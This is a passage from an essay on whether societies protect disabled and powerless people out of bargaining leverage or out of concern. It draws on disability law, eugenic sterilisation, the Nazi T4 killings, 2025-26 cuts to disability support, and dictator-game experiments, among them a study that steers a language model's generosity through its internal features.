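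Bargaining is a weaker explanation for whom the law put first. States had to give priority to children who were getting no education, and then to the most severely disabled of those whose education was inadequate. A New Hampshire school district later refused to teach Timothy W., a boy with profound disabilities, on the ground that he could not benefit. A trial judge agreed, but in 1989 a federal appeals court reversed the decision and held that a child need not show any ability to benefit. Under that ruling, a district must spend money on a pupil's education even if it can expect nothing in return.

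The 1975 law allowed the federal government to contribute up to 40 percent of the average cost of educating a pupil, but Congress has normally provided less than half of that maximum. Local taxpayers have paid much of the rest.

Some disabled children needed protection from their own parents' decisions. In 1982 a couple in Indiana refused routine surgery for their newborn son, known as Baby Doe, who had Down's syndrome and a blocked food pipe. He died six days after birth. Scotch describes how disability groups, many of whose members supported abortion rights, then joined anti-abortion groups to demand protection for such babies. In 1984 they won a limited law directing states to set up procedures for reporting and investigating cases where doctors withheld treatment because of a disability. The campaigners were strangers to the children they wanted to save, and a disabled newborn whose parents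 have decided against treatment has almost no bargaining power.

### The UN convention and guardianship

Disabled people helped draft the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Their slogan was "Nothing about us without us". Most countries have ratified the convention, but the United States has not. In December 2012 Bob Dole, a former Republican Senate leader with a serious war injury, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support ratification. Many of his old colleagues admired him but still voted no, and the vote of 61 to 38 was five short of the two-thirds needed.

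The most disputed part of the convention is Article 12, which says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In most countries, a court can appoint a guardian for a person who seems unable to make decisions. The guardian may decide where that person lives, what medical treatment they have and how to spend their money. Guardianship gives a powerless person a representative with legal authority, but it can also silence them, because doctors and officials start dealing with the guardian instead.

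Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down's syndrome, had a job and wanted to live with friends. Her mother and stepfather asked a court to make them her guardians, and for a time she had to live in group homes she disliked. In 2013 a judge let her live with her friends and made them her guardians for one year, while she learned to manage with their help.

The usual alternative is supported decision-making, in which other people explain the options and help communicate the choice, but the disabled person makes it. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) quotes the law professor Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia. When Saks was in hospital and meant to contest her commitment, her father, a lawyer, pointed out that she might have to report it on every application to practise law, and she thought he was exactly right.

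In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that countries must replace guardianship with support. It said that when nobody can discover what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, rather than on their own view of what is best for the person. This rule is sensible for a man who can no longer speak but whose friends remember his opinions, but much less helpful for a woman who has never understood what an operation is. Somebody else has to decide for her, and calling that person a supporter makes it harder to see who is responsible. Canada and Australia had ratified the convention with statements that it still allows others to decide in some cases.

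Kohn favours supported decision-making but thinks most American laws on it have backfired by giving supporters new powers while doing little for disabled people, who face a greater risk of exploitation as a result. She attributes this to an alliance of families who gain authority, disability advocates who distrust professional care, and conservatives who want lower public spending and less interference in family life. If she is right, proxies can use a law about someone else's rights to increase their own power. She would instead forbid courts to take away the decision-making rights of a person who can make decisions with help.

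### Section 504 in court, 2025 and 2026

A.J.T., a teenager in Minnesota, has a form of epilepsy that severely limits her physical and mental abilities. Her morning seizures are so frequent that she cannot go to school before noon. Her school district refused to teach her in the evening, so she got about four and a quarter hours of teaching a day, compared with six and a half for other pupils. Her parents won extra teaching under the education law, then sued for damages under Section 504 and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

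An appeals court required families suing over a disabled child's schooling to prove "bad faith or gross misjudgment", a harder test than other disability plaintiffs faced. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this special standard. Disabled pupils now face the same test as other people who sue under disability discrimination laws, although two justices suggested that the ordinary test might be too easy to meet.

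The government has also retreated from protecting disabled people against unjustified institutionalization. Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, who had intellectual and psychiatric disabilities, lived in a state hospital in Georgia. Medical professionals agreed that they could live in the community, but the state kept them in the hospital (Grossman 2026). In 1999 the Supreme Court held in *Olmstead* that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification is discrimination. Federal agencies took this ruling to support an "integration mandate", under which states must provide services in the most integrated setting that suits a person's needs. The Biden administration detailed this duty in new Section 504 regulations in May 2024.

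Seventeen states sued that September. Many objected mainly to a passage suggesting that gender dysphoria, distress about a mismatch between one's gender identity and one's sex, could count as a disability. After the Trump administration moved to exclude the condition, eight states left the suit, according to AJMC (2026). The other nine filed a new complaint in January 2026 challenging the integration mandate. In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that neither Section 504 nor the Americans with Disabilities Act imposes such a mandate on states' treatment of "mentally disabled individuals". The health department and the five states still suing it then jointly asked the court to strike the mandate from the department's regulations (Texas and HHS, *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026). The judge agreed on 23 September.

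LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) stresses that the order leaves both statutes and the 1999 ruling in force. But the order removes the clearest statement of what states have to do, while they are under pressure to cut spending on care.

The Justice Department's opinion concerned people with mental disabilities, many of whom find it hard to organise or sue. It did not change the rules on ramps and lifts. This is roughly what the leverage account predicts, since those with the least of it lost protection first. Another explanation is that the administration wants more people in institutions. In July 2025 President Trump told officials to encourage the commitment of homeless people with serious mental illness, and the integration mandate was an obstacle to that.

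The withdrawals from the lawsuit suggest that proxies still have some power. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that The Arc of Texas partly credited campaigning for the first eight withdrawals, although the change on gender dysphoria alone could explain those. That change cannot explain why Indiana, Kansas, Missouri and South Dakota left after January 2026, when the case was only about integration. Public pressure is a plausible reason, since The Arc's local chapters had campaigned against the suit.

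People in institutions now depend more on outsiders to bring their cases. In 2013 the Justice Department sued Florida for providing too little home care to children with complex medical needs, which had forced some families to put them in nursing facilities. The department won ten years later. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) suggests that disabled people themselves, private lawyers and charities may now have to bring many of these cases. A child in a nursing facility cannot hire a lawyer, and a family that could not arrange care at home may not be able to pay for one.

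## When protection was withdrawn

Laws that passed and lasted are a biased sample, because they leave out the times when a society stopped protecting people who could not resist. The leverage account predicts that the weakest lose protection first in such times, whereas protection that rests on concern should continue even when the people it covers are no longer useful. The two best-documented failures of protection in the twentieth century happened in the United States and Germany, which both had modern hospitals, courts and public care for disabled people.

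### Compulsory sterilisation in the United States

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Its supporters belonged to the eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Buchanan and Powell write that many eugenicists believed that poverty, crime and drunkenness came from inherited defects, and that people with these defects were having more children than everyone else. They blamed charity and public welfare for this and predicted that civilisation would collapse.

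Advocates of sterilisation also argued that it would save public money. In its 1926 *Eugenics Catechism*, the American Eugenics Society said that New York had spent over $2 million on the descendants of one couple, the Jukes, who could have been sterilised for less than $150. Virginia's legislators made a subtler argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court later repeated, that the state was supporting many "defective persons" who could safely leave its institutions and support themselves if they were unable to have children. This would save money only on people who could work, so the law was aimed mainly at the more capable residents and was less likely to be used on those too disabled ever to leave.

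Virginia chose Carrie Buck, aged 18, as its test case. Her foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She said she was pregnant because their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived at the institution, and a social worker thought Buck's baby daughter looked "not quite normal". Buck had a guardian, a lawyer and hearings in three courts, but her lawyer did almost nothing to help her. The legal historian Paul Lombardo found that he was a former director of the institution and a friend of the opposing lawyer, and that he called no witnesses for her.

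In May 1927 the Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) reasoned that because the country sometimes asked its best citizens to die for it, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". This is an argument from reciprocity, in which people who have taken more from the state than they gave owe it their fertility. Holmes ended: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's daughter, the third of those generations, later made her school's honour roll and died of an illness at eight.

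According to Teaching American History's introduction to Holmes's opinion, 31 states eventually had sterilisation programmes, which sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. In 1942, according to Today in Civil Liberties History, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising certain criminals. The justices objected that the law covered thieves but exempted embezzlers. The Court did not overrule *Buck v. Bell* in that case and has never done so since.

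Most states stopped sterilising people under their eugenics laws in the 1960s, and North Carolina stopped in 1977. By then geneticists had rejected the simple theory of heredity behind the laws, and the Nazis had discredited eugenics, though North Carolina carried out most of its sterilisations after 1945. Lawsuits also helped end the practice. In 1973 a federally funded programme in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, after their mother, who could not read, marked a consent form with an X. A federal court then barred the use of federal money to sterilise children and adults who could not consent. In 2022 the National Women's Law Center counted 31 states whose laws still let a judge approve the sterilisation of a disabled person who has not agreed to it.

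### The killings in Germany

Germany passed its own sterilisation law less than six months after Hitler took power in 1933, and sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had already published a book in favour of killing people they considered "unworthy of life", whom Hoche called ballast. Nazi propaganda repeated the eugenicists' cost calculations. One poster put the lifetime cost of a disabled man at 60,000 marks. Pupils had to work out how many homes, at 15,000 marks each, the country could have built for the 6 million marks it spent on an asylum.

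The killing began with children. In 1939 the family of a severely disabled baby asked Hitler to allow the baby to be killed, and Hitler sent his doctor, Karl Brandt, to arrange it. That August the interior ministry ordered doctors and midwives to report disabled children under three. Three medical experts read each report and decided, without seeing the child, whether he or she should live. Staff in about thirty hospital wards then killed the children with sedatives or by starving them. Historians estimate that they killed at least 5,000 children.

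For adults, Hitler signed a note in October 1939 and backdated it to 1 September, the first day of the war. It allowed doctors to grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients. He never issued a law, and murder remained a crime. The office that ran the programme was at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, which gave it the name T4. It worked as follows:

1. Asylums filled in a form for each patient, giving the diagnosis, the work the patient did and the names of any regular visitors.
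2. Psychiatrists marked the forms for life or death, usually without meeting the patient.
3. Buses took the chosen patients to one of six killing centres, where staff gassed them with carbon monoxide.
4. Officials sent the family an urn of ashes and a letter with a false cause of death.

By the end of August 1941 T4 had killed 70,273 people by its own count. Its statistician calculated that the killings would save about 885 million marks over ten years.

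The choice of victims fits the leverage account well. Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and other German historians compared the files of murdered patients with those of survivors, and found that the ability to do useful work made the most difference to who survived. T4 also told doctors in its guidelines to be cautious about veterans who had been wounded or had fought bravely. But T4 killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work, so usefulness was not its only criterion.

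The leverage account is much worse at explaining why the killing started. Lack of leverage made people with severe disabilities easy to kill, but they had no more leverage in 1925, when German asylums were housing and feeding them. The change was in who governed the country and what those rulers believed.

### Relatives, churches and the halt

T4's question about visitors suggests that its planners expected trouble from relatives. The historian Götz Aly argues that patients whose families visited and asked questions had a better chance of surviving. Officials made mistakes in their letters, such as blaming appendicitis for the death of a patient who no longer had an appendix. People living near the killing centres could see the smoke. In July 1940 Theophil Wurm, a Protestant bishop, complained to the interior minister. At the end of that year T4 closed its centre at Grafeneck, where local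 people knew what was happening, and moved staff to a new one at Hadamar.

Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killings on 3 August 1941 and told his congregation that he had reported them to the prosecutor as murder. He appealed to the commandment against killing, but also to his listeners' own interests, which is the insurance motive again. If the state could kill unproductive people, he said, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would injured workers or soldiers who came home disabled. Saying this to soldiers' families during a war was dangerous.

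People copied the sermon and passed it around, and British aircraft dropped it over Germany. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang Galen, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that hanging him would lose the government the support of Münster and much of Westphalia for the rest of the war. Galen therefore had leverage that the patients and less prominent people lacked. In 1943 the regime executed four Lübeck clergymen who had circulated his sermons, among other things.

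On 24 August 1941, three weeks after the sermon, Hitler told Brandt to stop the gassing. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him, because T4 had just killed about 70,000 people, the target its planners had set in 1939. Public anger probably did play a part, since the regime gave up the buses and smoking chimneys, which everybody could see, but continued the killing inside hospitals.

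The halt never applied to the children's wards. In ordinary asylums, doctors and nurses killed adults with drugs and hunger until the end of the war. In November 1942 Bavaria's interior ministry told asylums to give better food to patients who did useful work, at the expense of those who did not. Staff at Irsee in Bavaria killed a four-year-old boy on 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered. Estimates of the total killed range from about 200,000 for Germany and Austria to 300,000 with the occupied countries included.

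Proxies could save some people and make mass killing more awkward, but only if they knew about it, and secrecy prevented most of them from acting. They also spoke mainly for their own people. SS units had been shooting psychiatric patients in occupied Poland since the autumn of 1939, and those patients had no bishop whom Goebbels was afraid of offending. Bethel, a large Protestant institution, had earlier cooperated with the sterilisation law, but Pastor Friedrich von Bodelschwingh refused to fill in the forms and stalled, and most of his patients there survived.

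Some relatives did not want to protect their disabled children. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum for children in Saxony and opposed killing them, asked 200 parents and guardians whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. Of the 162 who replied, 119 said yes, and several added that they would rather not be told. The survey may overstate relatives' willingness, because agreeing on a form is easier than handing over a child, and these families had already sent the child away. But the answers are still evidence against the idea that love for relatives reliably protects disabled people, and T4's planners knew about them.

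### Inclusion as a luxury good

Buchanan and Powell explain such reversals by comparing people with water fleas. Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop, because armour uses energy and makes it harder to move. Buchanan and Powell think people's hostility to outsiders is conditional in the same way.

This is why they call inclusive morality a luxury good. It becomes common and stable only where people are safe and prosperous, and it erodes if danger returns or if enough people believe it has. Leaders who benefit from fear can create this belief even when there is no danger. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the term strange, and it does wrongly suggest something people could comfortably do without.

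Their evidence is that opposition to slavery and concern for animals became widespread around the time productivity began to grow rapidly in Britain and western Europe, and that racism tends to increase in severe economic downturns. People also become harsher towards immigrants during epidemics. These are correlations, and many other things changed in Britain after 1750.

The part about perceived danger fits eugenics very well. Eugenicists compared disabled people to plague-carrying vermin and to sewage in the water supply, and accused them of consuming what others produced. They argued that the emergency justified suspending individual rights, much as an epidemic justifies quarantine. Buchanan and Powell describe a Nazi manual that told teachers to teach the Golden Rule but explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". They also point out that propagandists need to call people subhuman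 only if the public already believes that human beings matter. T4's secrecy supports this, since a government confident of public approval would not have forged so many death certificates.

Real hardship explains only some withdrawals of protection. The historian Heinz Faulstich estimated that about 70,000 more German asylum patients died during the First World War, when the Allied blockade left the country short of food, than would have died in peacetime. They died because they were last in line for food, not because anyone had planned to murder them. Both the luxury-good hypothesis and the leverage account predict this when there is actual scarcity. But T4 began when Germany had full employment and was winning the war, and American legislators passed sterilisation laws in prosperous years as well as hard ones.

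Other countries fit the security explanation even less well. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure, while it was peaceful, democratic and growing rich. In 1931, during the Depression, Britain's House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against considering a bill for voluntary sterilisation. In 1940 Britain faced a far more realistic threat of invasion than Germany did, but it did not set out to kill its disabled citizens. Security therefore does not seem to guarantee protection, or to be strictly necessary for it.

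Buchanan and Powell could answer that they claim only that security helps, and that Swedish officials believed in a eugenic danger. But if a belief in danger is enough, researchers need to measure that belief before the protection disappears. Otherwise the hypothesis has the same weakness as the broad leverage account, because researchers can always find somebody who felt threatened.

### Sauer's objection

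Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much with the luxury-good hypothesis. They set out to refute conservatives who think that evolution tightly limits human sympathy. But if sympathy for outsiders grows only in rich and peaceful societies, Sauer says, then the conservatives are right about poor and violent ones, where people need it most. The hypothesis is also circular, since a society needs some peace between groups before it can become prosperous.

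One of his solutions is to change what disgusts people. Disgust is a stronger motive than sympathy, and people can learn and unlearn it quickly, as many unlearned their disgust at interracial marriage. For example, eugenicists had taught the public to find people like Willowbrook's residents disgusting, but viewers who saw the television pictures from Willowbrook were disgusted with the institution.

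Sauer mainly proposes relying less on people's feelings and more on institutions. He compares morality with science, which enabled people to reach the moon without any increase in the size of their brains. A market gets millions of strangers to cooperate in making a pen, although hardly any of them care about the person who will use it. Elections make ambitious politicians serve the majority, at least to some extent, because they lose power otherwise.

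This answer is sensible for groups that can trade or vote, but it applies much less well to the people whose inclusion puzzled Buchanan and Powell. Both of Sauer's examples, markets and elections, depend on the leverage people get from having something to sell or from voting, and a woman with a profound intellectual disability has neither kind.

Courts and inspectors can protect people who have nothing to offer in return, but they don't always do so. In the United States, Carrie Buck had a hearing and two appeals, and the courts approved her sterilisation. In Germany, murder remained illegal while the Nazi state killed disabled people, but the prosecutors who could have enforced the law did not. Institutions can make a decent minority more effective and maintain protection when the public is distracted. They still need some people inside them who care what happens to those they protect, or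 who answer to someone who does.

### Cuts to disability support since 2025

Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes and many disabled people. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law that will reduce federal Medicaid spending by an estimated $911 billion over ten years, or about 14 percent, according to *States' Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects* (Mohamed, Burns and Watts, 2025). The law does not explicitly change disability services, as Disability Scoop's *Congress Approves Nearly $1 Trillion In Cuts To Medicaid* (2025) reported. But federal rules require states to pay for nursing homes and leave most home care optional, so states can cut home care when money runs short. After the last major federal reduction, every state cut home care. Forty served fewer people, and 47 cut benefits or payments to providers.

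This supports Sauer's general point about institutions. Nursing-home care is safer from budget cuts because the law requires it, while home care depends on goodwill. Unfortunately, this means the law protects nursing-home care rather than the home care most people would prefer.

By late 2026 the effects were real but still hard to measure. KFF's *States' Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending in 2026* (2026) found that 46 of 49 states limited enrolment or spending in their main home care programmes, and that 43 limited the cost of particular services. Both figures were 44 out of 50 in the previous year's survey, which most states had answered before the law passed, so most of these limits are older than the law. Some Medicaid cuts may not begin until the 2028 budget year or later, according to KFF's *Medicaid and Upcoming State Budget Debates*.

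Berman, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Cuts, State Choices, and the Future of Aging and Disability Care*, counted at least 18 states that had proposed or made cuts to home care or otherwise put it at risk. Their list, written for an advocacy group, mixes proposals with laws. Idaho's $22 million cut is law, while the governor of Massachusetts proposed cutting $100 million from personal care and had agreement on only $32 million by July. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for California* (2026) describes how federal officials also held back $3.4 billion from California between May and October 2026, including $2.8 billion for home care. These were pauses, so the state may yet get some of the money.

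Proxies had some success. North Carolina reversed its cuts to providers' pay, and Colorado's governor paused limits on family carers' paid hours after families testified. The families were defending their own incomes as well as their relatives' care, which probably made them more persistent. More than 600,000 people were on waiting lists for home care, and it is harder for them to organise to defend a service they have never had.

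The luxury-good hypothesis does not explain these cuts very well. The United States was neither poor nor at risk of invasion in 2025, and the law that made the cuts also cut taxes. Federal officials have alleged widespread fraud in home care, which resembles the old complaint about people who take without contributing. But they have mostly accused providers and have not claimed that disabled people are a danger to the country.

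A spending cut can do great harm without anyone losing moral standing. *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump's DOJ Questions Legal Protections* (Armour, 2026) describes Mason, a 12-year-old autistic boy in Virginia whose Medicaid-funded aide allows his mother to work. If the state stopped paying for the aide, both their lives would get much worse, but Mason would still have a right to go to school, and starving him would still be a crime. The Justice Department's opinion that states need not provide care at home is more serious in this respect than a budget cut, because it would take away a claim Mason could make in court even when the state had plenty of money.

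The difference is not always clear in practice, since people can die of a budget cut. Bavaria's order of 1942 was, on its face, only a rule about rations. It was murderous because officials fed people according to their usefulness and knew that the rest would starve. The American law of 2025 makes nearly the opposite distinction. It requires many adults on Medicaid to work or lose their coverage, but exempts those whose disabilities prevent them from working, much as Vanderschraaf distinguished people who refuse to contribute from people who can't. Berman and colleagues expect some disabled people to lose their coverage anyway because of the paperwork.

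Britain also spared the people least able to work from benefit cuts. In 2025 its government dropped a plan to tighten the main disability benefit after more than 120 of its own MPs rebelled. It still went ahead with roughly halving a health supplement for most new claimants from April 2026, but kept the full rate for people who were dying or had severe lifelong conditions. If bargaining power decided who lost money, those claimants should have been among the first to lose it.

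## Experiments on how people and language models treat the powerless

Voters, relatives and budgets all influence governments at once, so it is hard to tell which of these led a government to protect or abandon a weak group. In a laboratory, a researcher can remove one person's power over another and keep everything else the same.

### The ultimatum and dictator games

Most of these experiments use one of the two games that Vanderschraaf combined in his repeated game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a recipient money, and if the recipient rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the offer. If people cared only about money, and knew this about each other, proposers would offer the smallest possible amount in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game.

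Real people are more generous. Matarazzo, Pizzini and Greco (2020), in *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, report that most ultimatum proposers offer between 40 and 50 percent, and that recipients tend to reject offers below 20 or 30 percent. Dictators give about 25 percent on average, though roughly a third give nothing and about 17 percent split the money evenly.

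So recipients who can't reject an offer still get a little more than half of a typical ultimatum offer. The strict version of the leverage account predicts that they would get nothing. The power to reject adds about 20 percentage points, which fits the modest version. Giving also varies a lot between dictators, and the selfish third give nothing.

Dictators who give may not care about the recipient. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which people dislike breaking the social norm of an equal split. Dictators who give for this reason would presumably keep more money in a society with a different norm.

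### Little power and no power

The dictator game removes all of the recipient's power at once. In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified ultimatum game to study what happens when the recipient has only some power. In the usual version of such a game, called the delta game, a rejection multiplies both players' shares by a number *δ* between 0 and 1. If *δ* is 0, both players get nothing after a rejection, as in the ultimatum game, and if *δ* is 1, a rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is a dictator.

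Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposer has 100 coins and offers 20.

| *δ* | Proposer's loss if the recipient rejects | Recipient's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An angry recipient can always make the proposer lose four coins for each coin the recipient gives up, but the total loss shrinks as *δ* rises. A proposer who worried only about rejection would therefore offer less as *δ* rises, and least when *δ* is 1.

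Handgraaf and colleagues found that offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the proposer. But proposers offered more to recipients who had no power at all than to those who could do them a little harm.

The researchers suggest that proposers see a recipient with a little power as an opponent in a negotiation, and expect opponents to look after themselves. When the recipient has no power, the proposer alone decides what that person gets, and feels responsible for it. In the experiments, this feeling of social responsibility accounted statistically for the rise in offers. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself, because the researchers changed the recipients' power and not the proposers' feelings. The explanation also fits an earlier study by van Dijk and Vermunt, which found in 2000 that dictators felt a stronger duty to share fairly than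 ultimatum proposers did, according to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*.

Recipients preferred more power to less and expected to receive the least money when they had none. That expectation was wrong in the experiment, but their preference is sensible outside it, because a dictator's sense of responsibility can fade within a week, and a recipient who has given up the power to reject offers has no way to complain.

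### Evidence for and against the rise

Matarazzo and colleagues list the study by Handgraaf and colleagues among a minority of studies in which dictators gave more than ultimatum proposers. Many other researchers found the reverse. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior*, for example, reports that proposers gave more when recipients held a veto, and that dictators were very likely to give nothing.

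These results conflict with the finding less than they seem to. Handgraaf and colleagues' most surprising claim is that people with no power get better offers than people with a little. An experiment that compares only full veto power with none cannot test this, because offers could fall as power decreases, partly recover when it reaches zero, and still be lower than under full veto power. A proper replication also needs to test intermediate levels of power.

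Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, varied the recipient's power but never reduced it to zero. Pairs of students in Zürich bargained online over who would do 300 tedious sums. If the recipient rejected the proposed division, the pair had to do 600, divided by a rule that favoured the proposer, the recipient or neither. In 98 completed games, proposers made the most selfish offers more often when the recipient was weak. But the amount that participants gave to the Red Cross did not depend on who had the power. This suggests that power changed how hard people bargained, not how much they cared about others. However, each version had only 30 to 38 games, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in donations.

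*Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* also suggests that people think differently about the two games. Students first played a rigged card game that left all of them with 19 tokens, but some had started with 10 and others with 40. Dictators who had nearly doubled their tokens gave away about 37 percent, while other dictators gave about 27 percent. Lucky ultimatum proposers instead became more selfish, so people apparently shared good luck with someone who depended on them but not with someone who could bargain. However, the tokens were worth nothing and the students were unpaid.

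Some of the laws described earlier resemble the pattern that Handgraaf and colleagues found. Britain's recent benefit cuts and the American schooling law of 1975 both favoured the most severely disabled people over others who were better able to protest. But the T4 psychiatrists had complete power over their patients, and most of them evidently felt no responsibility to keep the patients alive, perhaps because T4 divided the work among so many people.

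Sharing a decision can also weaken generosity in much milder settings. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, had two people bargain over money that they could also share with a powerless third person. Each bargainer shared with the third person only if the other would give the same. Similarly, legislators and taxpayers may each be willing to pay for a stranger's care but not to pay alone. A tax solves this problem by making everyone contribute. So people in a country may care far more about disabled people than their private giving suggests.

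### Whether people think the strong deserve better terms

Gauthier derived morality from bargaining, and psychologists have asked whether ordinary people's moral judgements work the same way. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, ran five experiments with 3,025 Americans. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To recover both, one man has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has the stronger bargaining position because he loses little if they do nothing. Participants thought it more appropriate for Sam to ask Frank to climb down than for Frank to ask Sam. They also judged a refusal more leniently when it came from the stronger party. Only who was stronger seemed to matter, since a bigger gap in power did not produce a bigger difference in judgement.

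This supports the leverage account, since the participants were bystanders with nothing to gain. But Frank also benefits far more from the climb, and the result could instead reflect the common view that whoever benefits most from a job should do it. The last experiment varied the characters' alternatives instead of the value of what they stood to lose, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because a person with poor alternatives also gains more from a deal. The stories also involve two men who can help each other, which leaves out the cases that matter most here, such as an infant who will freeze if nobody acts. People could easily think that bargaining power justifies better terms between two colleagues but is irrelevant to whether someone should feed a baby.

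Young children seem to start with a broad view of who must help. Marshall and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged five to ten heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by. The youngest children in all five countries thought even the stranger had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally kept the broader view, and in Uganda they were more likely than younger ones to hold it.

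In a second set of experiments, the person in need was an adult, and American children aged five to nine showed the same pattern. This suggests that the youngest children weren't answering out of self-interest, even though they depend on help the most. When asked why, the younger ones tended to mention how sad or badly hurt the person was. If this is right, people do not need to learn from bargaining or philosophy that a stranger's need matters, though some cultures later teach them that helping is someone else's job. However, these are opinions about duty, which require no sacrifice, and older children give away more of their own stickers even though they think strangers owe less.

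### Infant faces, pity and the capacity to feel

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks trigger an urge to look after whoever has them. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by editing photographs of babies to make these features stronger or weaker. Students rated the babies with stronger features as cuter and said they felt more inclined to care for them.

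The response to infant faces helps explain why people protect babies who can do nothing for them. It cannot explain why the law changed, because babies presumably looked much the same in the many societies where people killed some newborns. It also favours some children over others, as adoption agencies found when couples asked for girls with blue eyes. Adults with disabilities benefit little from it.

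People more often pity disabled adults. The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues found in 2002 that Americans tended to see disabled and elderly people as warm but not very competent, and to pity them. In a later survey by the same group, pity went together with both helping people and neglecting them. Pity gives people a reason to help someone but not to ask what that person wants. The public showed the same mixture of help and neglect toward residents of large institutions in the 1950s, paying for their food and beds and then forgetting about them.

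Sympathy may also have less effect than people expect. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019) tried to induce empathy in some of their 474 participants before a dictator game with 10 euros, but the attempt did not increase giving.

A more stable influence is the belief that a being can suffer. In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues asked people to sort 30 entities, from family members to villains, chickens and trees, by how much moral concern they deserved. People who included more entities were more willing to say they would make sacrifices for others. The paper also cites earlier research in which people gave more moral standing to beings they thought capable of feeling. Buchanan would call this subject-centred morality, and it covers people with profound disabilities. But Crimston and colleagues did not vary how much power the entities had, so we cannot conclude from their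 results that power makes no difference.

### What small stakes and willing volunteers cannot show

A player in the dictator game who gives away a quarter of ten dollars loses $2.50, while a family or a state that supports a severely disabled person for life may spend millions. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled the results of experiments that used different sums. According to Matarazzo and colleagues, such research has found that dictators give a smaller share as the sum grows. This trend is not encouraging, though one cannot extrapolate from it to a fifty-year commitment.

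Dictators also give less when they believe they have earned the money and when nobody can find out what they did. Both conditions are common outside the laboratory, where most powerful people think they deserve what they have and institutions can hide what happens inside them. In most versions of the game, the dictator cannot take money from the recipient. The economist John List found in 2007 that far fewer people gave anything when the rules also let them take some of the other player's money. Part of the apparent generosity in the standard game may therefore be a wish to avoid choosing the meanest option.

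The recipients in dictator games are usually anonymous students or online workers who are powerless for only a few minutes. They are not ill, hungry or disabled, so people may be less generous to them than to someone in real need. Many of the volunteers are also students in rich countries, and customs differ elsewhere. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes ultimatum games in Papua New Guinea in which recipients often rejected offers of more than half, possibly because a large gift creates a debt that is hard to repay. Where people see gifts this way, someone who can never repay may be worse off than the average dictator game suggests.

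### Language models as dictators

Researchers now run the same games on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, divide 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4 percent on average, well above the human figure. It gave 49.1 percent when the prompt described the decision-maker as "generous" and 22.1 percent when "selfish" replaced that word.

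Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, and picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. One group of these features was also active when the model worked through reasoning problems. When the researchers kept the generous prompt but set this group to its values from the selfish prompts, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Changing other features had much less effect.

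By combining the differences, the researchers could also push the model towards generosity or selfishness without any description in the prompt. The push worked in other games too, including the trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope that the other player will return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 percent, but it invested 43.2 percent after a generous push and 2.8 percent after a selfish one. So the model's giving depends on something fairly general inside it, which the researchers can strengthen or weaken.

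That something is probably closer to a preference for equal shares than to concern for the weak. The fairness features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely. Pushing the model toward generosity also raised the smallest offer it would accept as a recipient in the ultimatum game, which one would not expect from kindness.

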